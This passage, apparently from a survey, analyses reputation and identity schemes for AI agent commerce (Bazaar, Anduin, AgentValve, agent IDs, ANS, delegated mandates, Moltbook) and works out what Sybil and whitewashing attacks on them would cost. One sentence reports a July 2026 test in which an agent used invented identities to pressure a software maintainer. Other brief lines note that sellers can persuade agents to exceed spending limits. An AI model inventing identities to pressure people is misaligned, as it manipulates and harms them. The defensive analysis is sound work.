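*SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, connects this family of defences to the theory of random walks, which also underlies EigenTrust. These defences all need links that an attacker cannot easily obtain, but software agents have no old friends or colleagues to provide them.

Sales can provide the links instead. Post, Shah and Mislove designed *Bazaar* (2011) in response to frauds such as that of an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, fabricated praise and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. In their design, a marketplace operator links any two users who have completed a sale with each other and sets the link's capacity to the total value of their sales. Before each purchase, the operator computes the maximum flow from the buyer to the seller and flags the purchase as possible fraud if that flow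 is less than the price.

Suppose a seller has hundreds of dollars of invented sales with its own Sybils, but only one real sale, worth $5. The flow from any honest buyer to the seller is then at most $5. If a buyer places a $5 order, the operator holds that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. A positive rating releases the capacity and creates a direct link between the buyer and the seller. A negative rating permanently removes the capacity, whichever Sybil made the sale. The hold prevents the parallel attack and also stops a seller from cheating twenty customers before the first complaint appears.

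Post and colleagues tested the design on 90 days of eBay's British auctions, with almost 8.9 million purchases in five categories. The design would have flagged over £164,000 of sales that ended in negative feedback.

### How agents pay through x402

Bazaar needs an operator that sees every sale. The x402 payment system already creates a public record of many purchases by AI agents. An agent asks a server for data, and the server replies with a price and HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

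Most of these payments are in USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Circle issues USDC, so it has a commercial interest in showing that x402 payments are a good basis for reputation.

Ramji and colleagues at Circle collected 66,073,201 payments from 16 blockchains over 157 days, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments went from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

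### How Anduin rates a provider

Anduin starts from the providers a buyer has already paid, which Ramji and colleagues call the buyer's known providers. It then looks for other buyers that have paid the same providers (co-users) and new providers those co-users have paid.

Suppose the publisher's agent has paid a dictionary service $4. Two co-users have also paid the dictionary service, one $8 and the other $1, and each has paid the same amount again to a translation agent that is new to the publisher. Trust can run from the publisher through the dictionary service and either co-user to the translator. Anduin has three rules for measuring it:

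- **Flow.** The rating is the maximum flow from the publisher to the translator. The publisher's own $4 is the narrowest point, so the rating is 4.
- **Sum.** Each co-user gets a separate copy of the publisher's $4. The first counts for 4 and the second, who spent only $1, counts for 1. The rating is 5.
- **Amplified flow.** The publisher's $4 is multiplied by the number of co-users who have paid both services, which is two, and the co-users share the resulting 8. The first co-user can carry all of it, so the rating is 8.

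The flow rule is the strictest, because no provider can score more than the buyer has spent. But many providers then reach the same maximum, and 78 per cent of the buyers in the test had ties between providers.

An attacker's Sybils can pay the attacker's own translation agent any amount and lose only the fees. But to count as co-users, they must also pay the dictionary service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, a fake provider's rating cannot exceed the total its Sybils have paid to the buyer's known providers. Splitting the money among more Sybils doesn't raise this limit.

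### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues calculated them from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days, and 813 of those paid an established provider they had not used before. The test covers these 813, who had an average of 381 candidates to choose from.

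The amplified rule put the provider that the buyer actually chose in first place for 23.6 per cent of buyers. Ranking by overall usage did so for 3.7 per cent, and counting co-users for 23.2 per cent. The amplified rule is much more expensive to attack than a count of co-users. Getting a fake provider to first place for all 813 buyers would cost $8,259 under the amplified rule, or 20 per cent of everything those buyers had spent, compared with $358, or 0.9 per cent, if the ranking only counted co-users.

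The table gives each rule's accuracy for the version used to calculate the attack costs, so the figure for amplified flow is slightly below 23.6 per cent.

| Rule | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in every buyer's top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
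| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Reaching first place by overall usage is very expensive because the leading provider had received millions of payments, but the providers behind it had received far fewer. Under the amplified rule, a place in the top 25 costs only 68 cents per buyer. An agent that asks several highly ranked providers for an offer is therefore much cheaper to reach than one that always takes the first. An attacker can also target a single rich buyer. Reaching first place for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

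### Gaps in the guarantee

The proof assumes that the attacker's provider has never served an honest buyer. If the translation agent has one genuine customer, the co-user who spent $8, its amplified rating is 4. Its owner can then create a Sybil that pays one cent each to the dictionary service and the translation agent. That makes two co-users, so the publisher's $4 counts twice and the rating rises to 8. The sum rule doesn't have this weakness, since the Sybil would add only one cent to the rating.

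The limit also applies to each provider separately, and unlike Bazaar, Anduin never uses up the capacity behind a rating. Once a Sybil has spent $4 at the dictionary service, it can pay 25 of its owner's translation agents and give each a rating of 4. The extra ratings cost only fees. If one of the agents cheats a customer, the owner can drop it and carry on with the next, which makes whitewashing cheap again.

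Even the basic cost of an attack may be lower than the table suggests. Attackers receive real services for the money they spend at honest providers, and a business that needs those services anyway may already have made the payments. In calculating attack costs, Ramji and colleagues also added an average fee of 1.7 cents to the weight of every payment. If a facilitator covers the fee, a Sybil that buys something for a tenth of a cent gains 1.8 cents of weight. Counting only the purchase price would close this loophole and hardly affect accuracy.

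### What a payment shows

A payment shows that somebody was willing to pay, but not necessarily that they were satisfied. *A402* (2026), which proposes tying payments to the delivery of services, points out that x402's facilitators submit payments without verifying that the provider did the work. A publisher that pays for a useless translation leaves the same record as one that pays for a good translation.

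Anduin's guarantee also requires that all the buyer's known providers be honest, and a single fraud can break this condition. If the publisher loses $10 to a fraudulent translator, the translator becomes a known provider. Its owner's Sybils can then pay $10 to the translator and $10 to another of the owner's agents, which costs the owner only the fees. Under the flow rule, the publisher's $10 loss now gives that second agent a rating of 10. The publisher could remove the translator from its list, but Anduin has no way to pass the complaint on to other buyers.

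Repeated payments are better evidence, because a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, instead of the amount paid, the amplified rule's accuracy rose to 25.5 per cent. But 51 per cent of buyer-provider pairs had dealt with each other only once.

Many x402 payments don't come from independent customers. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on the Base blockchain over 280 days to June 2026. They classed 21.2 per cent as fictitious because an address paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 63.8 per cent stayed within groups of addresses that shared a source of funds or showed other signs of a connection. The remaining 15 per cent went outside such groups, but some of those may have involved connections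 the researchers couldn't detect.

In one of these groups, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98 per cent of the money back to the account that had funded the wallets. Ling and colleagues note that a platform holding its customers' money might produce a similar pattern while serving real demand. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

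Anduin would ignore most of this traffic if a buyer had no connection to the group. But some of the 813 buyers in the test might be wallets under common control. If one program directs fifty wallets to the same services in the same order, a rule that follows co-users will predict their purchases very well without measuring the services' quality. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an address to itself, but this leaves payments between different addresses with the same owner.

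### How AgentValve limits losses

AgentValve uses ratings as well as payments, and it limits the size of a payment instead of ranking providers. It works much like Bazaar, but a program on a blockchain takes the place of the marketplace operator:

1. Software outside the blockchain searches for paths from the buyer to the provider with enough free capacity for the payment. The program on the blockchain only checks the result, which is much cheaper than searching.
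2. If the paths are valid, the program transfers the money and reserves the same amount of capacity along them. Other payments can't use that capacity in the meantime.
3. If the buyer leaves a positive rating, the program releases the capacity and adds the value of the payment to a direct link from the buyer to the provider. A neutral rating, or none by the deadline, only releases the capacity. A negative rating removes it permanently.

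A cheated buyer doesn't get its money back, but its complaint protects other buyers by reducing the capacity of the links that led to the fraudster. At any moment, honest agents together can lose no more on open and new payments than the capacity of their links to dishonest ones.

This limit can grow over time. If the translation agent earns $2 profit on each $10 job, a hundred good jobs bring it $200 and add $1,000 to the capacity leading to it. It could then steal about $1,000 and leave. AgentValve prevents invented sales from increasing the amount an agent can steal this way, but honest sales still increase it.

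The limit also depends on buyers noticing fraud in time. A publisher that can't read Finnish might not learn that a translation is useless until after the deadline for ratings. By then the program will have released the capacity, and the translator can use it to cheat someone else. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up the capacity behind honest payments for longer.

### Malicious buyers

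Dishonest buyers can use complaints to harm the network. An attacker could pay one of its own providers along paths through honest agents, then complain each time. Every complaint destroys capacity that honest agents need to trade.

In AgentValve, the attacker must first pay for access to those paths. A dishonest agent gains capacity to an honest one only by paying it for a job and rating the job positively. The complaint also uses up this capacity. If a path can have at most H links, at least one must lead from the attacker to an honest agent, so at most H − 1 can connect honest agents. Each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can therefore destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between them. With a limit of six links, $100 of payments could destroy up to $500 of capacity.

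Zhang and colleagues reached this bound exactly in a network built for the purpose. In a network based on real Ethereum transfers, the average damage was at most 3.6 times the payments. However, the calculation leaves out refunds and the value of the services the attacker receives, so the attack may cost less than the payments. A malicious buyer can also avoid complaining, keep capacity reserved until the deadline, and then reserve it again.

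It also matters which links are removed. In the Ethereum network, removing the most important link disconnected 12 per cent of the pairs of agents that had a path between them, and removing the top 1 per cent of links disconnected 36 per cent.

### Testing AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 Sybils to the Ethereum network and to an artificial one. The possible loss under AgentValve stayed the same, while it grew 10,000-fold under two simple rules that added up all positive ratings or sales. They kept the capacity of the links from honest agents to the attacker fixed, so the result follows from the cut bound. The experiment confirms that the idea works as intended, but it did not test how hard it would be for an attacker to acquire more links.

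Today's market is far from having enough links, as the Ethereum network shows. The network contains 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links between them. Zhang and colleagues derived the links from transfers between the owners, treating every transfer as a satisfactory purchase. Fewer than 2 per cent of possible buyer-provider pairs have any path between them. Even between connected pairs, the paths lacked the capacity for 44 of 100 requests, which were for payments of up to about $12.

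AgentValve approved 50 of the 100 requests with up to eight paths per payment, each up to ten links long, and 13 with a single path of at most two links. Longer paths help honest buyers, but a limit of ten links would let malicious buyers destroy up to nine dollars of capacity for each dollar they pay. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, AgentValve approved nearly all requests with two paths of up to ten links.

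On Ethereum, approving a payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21, and submitting a rating costs extra. The approval alone costs 4 to 21 times x402's median payment of one cent, but at most about 2 per cent of the price of a $10 translation. Posting a rating on Base costs only about a twentieth as much as on Ethereum, so a cheaper blockchain might bring the approval cost down to a cent or less. That would still be a large share of a one-cent purchase.

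### Agents without links

A new buyer has no known providers, so Anduin cannot rate anyone for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a list of approved providers, but the buyer must then trust whoever compiles it. A new provider stays unrated until a co-user tries it.

AgentValve provides a few trusted starting nodes for newcomers, similar in purpose to EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A new buyer can make its first payment through one of these nodes if the node has a link to the provider. This arrangement depends on the starting nodes being honest, because a dishonest one could recommend fraudulent providers to every new buyer.

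A new provider pays newcomer dues in the form of a non-refundable fee and receives a link of the same value from a starting node. For $10, the translation agent could accept $10 jobs and would recover the fee after five of them. A fraudster that pays $10 gains enough capacity to steal $10, so it makes no profit unless its victim fails to complain. Honest newcomers have it easier in Bazaar, where they can ask friends to vouch for them or put down a refundable deposit.

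Each starting node also has a limited budget for new links. An attacker could buy up the whole budget, try to recover the fees through fraud, and leave honest newcomers waiting until the node can offer more links.

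## Credentials that tie an agent to the person or company behind it

An agent with no payment history or ratings may still belong to a company that has traded for fifty years. A credential can prove that connection before the agent does its first job, and it gives customers somebody to hold responsible if the job goes wrong.

### What an ID would contain

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems should carry IDs. Each ID would combine an identifier for one instance with a set of attributes, which could be any information that helps others decide whether to deal with that instance. They suggest starting with three attributes: documentation of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to any instances that created this one or were created by it. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's agent operates critical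 infrastructure.

The links matter when agents create other agents. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user starts an agent that makes scam phone calls through sub-agents at several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, so when victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, only more slowly. A careful scammer could also avoid the link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand.

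An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, or attach someone else's genuine ID to its own agent. Encrypted connections prevent the alteration, and the issuer's signature exposes the invented ID. To prevent the third attack, the issuer has to bind the ID to the messages of the agent instance it was issued to, so that a copy is useless by itself. Even a genuine ID can contain outdated information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original documentation.

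Dishonest owners have no reason to identify their agents voluntarily, so others have to require it. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs before large transfers. Websites could use IDs to report a malfunctioning agent to the company that runs it, which can shut the agent down everywhere, while a website can only block it on its own pages. Large companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, much as web browsers warn users about sites without a valid certificate.

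Chan and colleagues recommend trying IDs first for large payments and for services that agents use to contact people. They want websites to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests those agents can make, which would be a form of newcomer dues.

### Registering an agent under a domain name

The Agent Name Service (ANS) identifies agents by domain names, which most companies already have. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) introduced the idea, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) revised it. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would benefit if every agent needed one.

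The owner of the Finnish translation agent would register it as follows:

1. The owner sends a registration authority the agent's domain, a version number, an address where other software can reach the agent, and the public half of a new cryptographic key. The owner keeps the private half.
2. The authority checks that the owner controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a particular code in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domains.
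3. The authority obtains two certificates for the agent. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain. The other covers both the domain and the version number, and the owner has to get a new one whenever it changes the agent's software.
4. The authority adds the registration to a public log in which nobody can change or delete earlier entries without being found out.
5. The authority sends the owner the certificates, and the owner publishes DNS records that point to the log entry.

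Before it sends the manual, the publisher's agent can check the translation agent's web certificate. It can also compare the certificate with a fingerprint published in DNS, and confirm in the log that the registration exists and is still valid. Courtney and colleagues call these three levels of checking Bronze, Silver and Gold. The levels describe how much the publisher's agent has checked, so a Gold result does not mean the translation agent does good work. The publisher's agent can also present its own certificate, so that each side learns the other's domain.

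To make tampering visible, the log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it signs and publishes. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. The operator needs only about 30 hashes to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries, because a billion halved 30 times is about one.

However, the same company may run both the authority and the log, and could then record false registrations. Courtney and colleagues propose also publishing the final number on an independent ledger. This would stop the company from changing past entries in the log, but it could still add false ones.

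The ANS draft opens with a payment agent that has to decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, when an attacker may have set up a fake agent under a similar domain. The minimum registration doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker controls the similar domain and its agent can pass all three levels of checking. If the payment agent already knows the supplier's correct domain, an ordinary web certificate would expose the fake. Otherwise it needs a verified company identity, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for organisations), which is optional in ANS.

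ANS is more useful for keeping a record in one place because the domain stays the same when the software changes, so ratings can accumulate under it. If a different operator registers an agent under the same domain, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. Under ERC-8004, by contrast, whoever buys an agent's token also gets its ratings.

The owner of a domain can create any number of subdomains for free. Courtney and colleagues describe ratings attached to the full name, including the subdomain, so a cheat could drop one subdomain and continue under another at no cost unless the authority charges for each registration. Customers would have to group ratings by the main domain, or by the company's identifier if it has supplied one.

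Under Courtney and colleagues' design for ANS, businesses can verify only which version of an agent's software its owner declared and when. The design leaves checking the software that is actually running for future work. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026), Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, claims more for ANS. He writes that businesses can use it to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. He also writes that ANS would confirm what agents are authorised to do, but according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, applications still have to decide that for themselves.

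### Giving an agent a limited mandate

A seller may know which publisher an agent belongs to without knowing whether the publisher has allowed it to spend money. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect to prove that an agent has this kind of permission. These standards are used for buttons like "Sign in with Google" and for the permission screens that let a calendar app read somebody's travel bookings.

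Suppose an editor at the publisher wants an agent to buy the Finnish translation through a marketplace for no more than $15.

1. The editor logs in to an OpenID provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token identifying the editor.
2. The editor registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains its identifier and possibly a description of its abilities and limitations.
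3. The editor signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can use it with a different user or agent. It also contains the limits (one Finnish translation, from this marketplace, for up to $15), an expiry time, and an address where others can check whether the editor has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents all three tokens with its order. The marketplace checks them, confirms that the order is within the limits, and charges the card it already has on file. The agent never handles the card number.

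South and colleagues recommend writing the limits as exact rules that ordinary software can enforce. A language model can draft the rules from the editor's instructions, but the editor should approve them. A dishonest seller might persuade the agent that the editor really wants a $40 translation, but a marketplace that enforces a $15 limit will still reject the order. The approval step is less reliable, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

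The agent could also present the same mandate twice. If two copies of the agent place an order at the same moment, and the marketplace checks only the signatures, the editor pays for two translations. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money before a purchase goes through and then issuing a credential that works only once. Bazaar reserves capacity for a similar reason.

The publisher's agent might also pass the job to a purchasing agent at another company. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, argues that each such step should only be able to narrow the authority. The purchasing agent could then receive a limit of at most $15. With existing tokens, often only the issuer enforces this rule, and the marketplace cannot verify that it was followed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*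 (2026) notes that cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but a language model may still decide how much of that authority to pass on.

### What is known when a purchase goes wrong

Suppose the agent orders a $40 translation and the marketplace accepts. The delegation token shows that the editor allowed only $15, so the marketplace should have refused. The limit could matter in court because, under the law of agency, a principal can be bound by an act it never authorised if a reasonable outsider would have thought it was authorised. A marketplace that had received a signed $15 limit could hardly argue that it thought the $40 order was authorised.

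South and colleagues also cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, one party may be able to escape the consequences of an error if the other skipped an agreed security procedure that would have caught it. But they caution that courts have not settled how the older rules apply to AI agents.

If the agent stays within the limits but orders a translation of the wrong manual, the tokens show that the editor authorised this kind of purchase, and the publisher probably has to pay. They don't show whether the editor gave a vague instruction, the model misread it, or an attacker misled the agent. Finding that out requires a log of what the agent read and did. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another IETF draft, proposes records that would let an investigator reconstruct every step from the user's intention to the final action.

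A thief who steals the agent's key and tokens can place orders that appear to come from the editor. The spending limit and expiry time keep the loss small, but the evidence still implicates the editor. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show that an ID system has failed, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Finally, the translation may be useless even if the order was correct. The three tokens identify the buyer, so the editor can't use them to find the seller. The translation agent needs its own credential, such as an ANS registration that includes a verified company, so that the publisher knows whom to complain to. The publisher is unlikely to sue over $10, but it can leave a bad rating that the company can't escape by renaming its agent.

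Courts can already enforce a company's responsibility for an agent when that responsibility is clear. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer, and it lost. Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, but a marketplace that receives an order from an unknown agent doesn't know who is behind it. Credentials could identify that person or company.

### Drafts, products and laws in late 2026

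Most of the shared standards are still drafts. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that how to identify agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127 in November. In a joint session, the OAuth working group and WIMSE, which works on the identities of running programs, discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.

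Another session, AUDIT, covered tracing what agents do for people across different services. It was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to gauge whether there is enough interest and agreement to start formal work. The IETF had declined an earlier request for such a session in July, according to the document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

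Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors renew or replace it. Courtney and colleagues' version of ANS was due to expire on 15 October 2026. By then ANS was moving to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans in June, and the project joined on 10 November with the support of eleven organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026).

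AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project and an early user of ANS, can check the ANS identities of agents in its directory. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that the foundation calls the ANS specification "formalized", but the ANS project's website still describes its specifications as drafts under active development.

Companies have moved faster with their own products. InformatiqueNews' *DNS-AID transforme le DNS en annuaire pour agents IA* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM all offer agent registries or management systems, mostly tied to their own platforms. Microsoft's system gives an agent a managed identity much like a human user's.

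*Provable Authority* describes two payment schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to shops. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction. Vendors often call such checks "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks.

The vendor Vouched demonstrated its identity and delegation scheme to a World Wide Web Consortium group in April 2026. The minutes, *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), also record that the group had banned all non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message could be attributed to a person.

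Courtney and colleagues claim that regulators are moving towards mandatory identities for agents, but their evidence is weak. They cite a request for public comments on the security of AI agents, which a centre at the US standards institute, NIST, issued in early 2026 and which doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. They also cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which is law but requires only that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. As Chan and colleagues point out, people can know this without knowing which system it is.

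### Known companies and unknown ones

A valid credential doesn't show that a translation will be good. Courtney and colleagues accept this and say the registration authority answers only the question "Who are you?". They leave security audits and reputation to other organisations.

A credential can still help a buyer choose, because a company's reputation from other business carries over to its agent from the first day. If a well-known translation firm registers an agent, buyers can expect the firm to protect its reputation. A student who registers an equally good agent gets an equally valid credential but has no reputation for buyers to rely on. Credentials may make it harder for honest newcomers to compete, especially if buyers stop trying agents from unknown companies.

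### Tracking the user

An agent that shows the same key or identifier everywhere makes it easy for websites to combine what they know about its user. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Ordinary web tracking might reveal that this person had looked at airline websites, but the agent's requests could reveal the reason for the trip.

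South and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal adds to this risk, because the OpenID provider takes part in every login and could build a profile of the user. One remedy is for the provider to give each website a different identifier for the same user. The marketplace would still recognise the editor on later visits, but it couldn't match the editor's purchases with the airline's records.

This arrangement is close to what Friedman and Resnick wanted, an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. It would stop whitewashing within a marketplace if the provider allowed each person only one account. But two marketplaces could no longer warn each other about the same cheat, and the provider would still know about every login.

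The provider's role shrinks if users store signed credentials themselves and reveal only the part that a website needs. Flanagan notes that a service can establish that an agent has authority without necessarily knowing who gave it. For example, an agent might prove that a registered company has authorised it to spend $15 without revealing which employee gave the order. South and colleagues consider such credentials better for privacy, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID already handles well, such as cancelling a token.

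ANS carries less risk of central surveillance because its public log contains registrations, not purchases. However, an agent that consults the log before every deal reveals to the log's operator whom it is about to deal with. It can avoid this if the other agent supplies a signed receipt from the log, because checking the receipt doesn't require contacting the operator. The document that carries the receipt is optional, so not every agent will have one.

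### Who can refuse a credential

If every marketplace demands the same credential, whoever issues it can shut an agent out of all of them. Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who run agents on their own computers and have no AI company to issue an ID. They suggest a service similar to Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates easy to get by automating the process.

Having several issuers would reduce the power of each. The ANS design allows any organisation to run a registration authority, but Courtney and colleagues list a network of many authorities as future work. GoDaddy employees hold three of the five initial seats on the project's steering committee, according to It's FOSS. The committee must hold its first election within a year, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

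Having more issuers also gives a fraudster more chances to find a careless one, since a fraudster refused by one can try the next. Marketplaces then have to decide which issuers to trust, and if they accept only the two or three best known, those few can again exclude whomever they like.

### Shell companies

In Friedman and Resnick's formula, (G − N) + c, credentials raise c, the price of a new identifier. If customers require a verified company, a fraudster who wants a new name needs a new company. Suppose that setting one up, including registrations, costs $300. The fraudster recovers this with 38 careless translations at $8 each. If it can deliver a hundred before complaints stop it, it makes $800, or $500 after paying for the company, and it can set up the next company in advance.

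The same $300 is a serious obstacle for an honest hobbyist, who earns $2 a job and would need 150 jobs to recover it. A higher price would deter more fraudsters but exclude more hobbyists, which is the problem Friedman and Resnick found with entry fees.

An issuer could instead check who owns each company and turn away people whose earlier companies cheated their customers. South and colleagues suggest linking an agent's mandate to a verified person, which would make this easier. Even then, a fraudster could pay somebody with a clean record to register the next company. Chan and colleagues expect that ID owners would hesitate to lend their IDs, because a borrower could permanently damage the owner's reputation. That risk would not deter someone who has no other use for the ID and needs the money.

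## Moltbook and proposals to limit accounts per person

Checking who owns each agent costs money, and many open systems don't do it. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026, began with hardly any checks. AI agents post, comment and vote there, while people are only supposed to watch. The votes add up to a public score called karma.

### Opening an account

In Moltbook's first days, an owner signed up their agent by sending it a link to a file of instructions, as Willison describes in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The agent registered itself and sent back a claim link, and the owner posted on X to confirm that the agent was theirs. The instructions also included checking the site at intervals of four hours or more.

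On 30 January, Moltbook's home page listed 32,912 agents. A few days later the site claimed 1.5 million. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site did not limit the rate of registrations. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he could register a million agents in minutes. Wiz also found that the site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post by sending the same kind of request as an agent.

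Wiz was able to count the human owners because Moltbook had left its database open. The site sent every visitor's browser code that contained a database key. Such a key is safe if the database limits what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not set those limits. The database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 registered agents.

The database also contained every agent's login key, so anybody could have posted as the site's best-known agents. Wiz was able to edit an existing post. Moltbook fixed the problems within about three hours of Wiz's first message, but until then readers could not be sure that a post came from the account named on it.

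### What the number of accounts shows

The figures don't quite establish Wiz's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), in a copy dated January, allowed each X account to claim only one agent. If the site enforced that rule, the 17,000 owners had claimed at most 17,000 agents, and nearly all the others were unclaimed registrations. But Li (2026) writes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that one human account could control hundreds of agents. The average of 88 agents per owner may therefore describe real fleets, or it may mostly reflect abandoned registrations whose owners are unknown.

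A few people may also have created a large share of the accounts. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, citing the BBC, reports one researcher's estimate that about 500,000 accounts came from a single address.

Intent is harder to establish. Somebody who registers half a million accounts may be planning to flood the site with votes, but they may also be testing it, playing a prank or trying to make it look popular. It becomes a Sybil attack only if the accounts pass as separate parties, and most of them apparently did nothing. In the site's first fourteen days, Li found posts or comments by 55,932 agents, fewer than 4 per cent of 1.5 million. (Another 39 per cent of the comments had no author's name.)

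Karma would have been an obvious target. One record that Wiz published shows an agent called KingMolt with a karma score of 502,223 and 18 followers. Wiz doesn't explain the score, which could have come from thousands of accounts voting or from a direct change to the open database.

AI agents, like people, can invent identities. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, an agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer.

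### Who was posting

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Li tried to determine from the timing of posts whether people were behind them. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that a person tells to post will do so at irregular times.

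Li took 9,838 accounts with at least five posts and divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap. The result is 0 for a perfectly regular account and rises as the timing becomes more erratic. Li classified the 15.3 per cent of accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest unclassified. None of the six famous themes that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous account.

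However, an agent can post irregularly without any human involvement. An agent that checks the site exactly every four hours and decides at random each time whether to post, with even odds, scores about 0.7. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. An agent that posts every four hours for nine days, apart from one two-day outage, scores about 1.3 and looks human-influenced.

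Li's main confirmation comes from a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, which would fit owners paying close attention to their agents. But elsewhere Li writes the opposite, that the scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. The timing categories were also not significantly associated with promotional language or with the owners' X profiles. The study gives good reason to doubt that the famous posts were spontaneous, but its percentages are not a reliable count of human-directed accounts.

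The evidence of coordination is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in this part of Li's analysis (32 per cent), and they wrote nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a new post, so unrelated programs would be unlikely to comment this close together. Li first attributes all four to one person, but then finds their comments unusually varied and allows that there may have been several operators.

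Other researchers have made different assumptions about the site. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) treats its data cautiously because Moltbook did little or nothing to verify who operated an account. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that all the participants are language-model agents, with no human users involved. If people wrote many of the posts or told agents to write them, the second study's results partly describe human behavior.

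### Moltbook under Meta

Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta's Vishal Shah, who praised the team for creating a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The site's terms had made the agents responsible for what they posted. DigitalToday reports that new terms made users fully responsible after the purchase.

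Most agents on Moltbook still have no verified owner. On 1 October, the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, and 214,000 of them (7.3 per cent) had a verified owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). To claim an agent, an owner has to confirm an email address and post a code on X.

Moltbook links agents to their owners' X accounts. This is the closest it comes to proof of personhood, but it falls well short because somebody with twenty X accounts can pass as twenty owners. When Wiz examined Moltbook, the site also displayed owners' X names publicly, so an honest owner gave up some privacy without proving that they were a distinct person.

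Moltbook has also added a test meant to be easy for an AI and hard for a human. Exame points out that a person can still write a program that gets an AI to solve the test and then posts whatever the person wants. The test also doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, because a thousand agents with one owner can all pass it.

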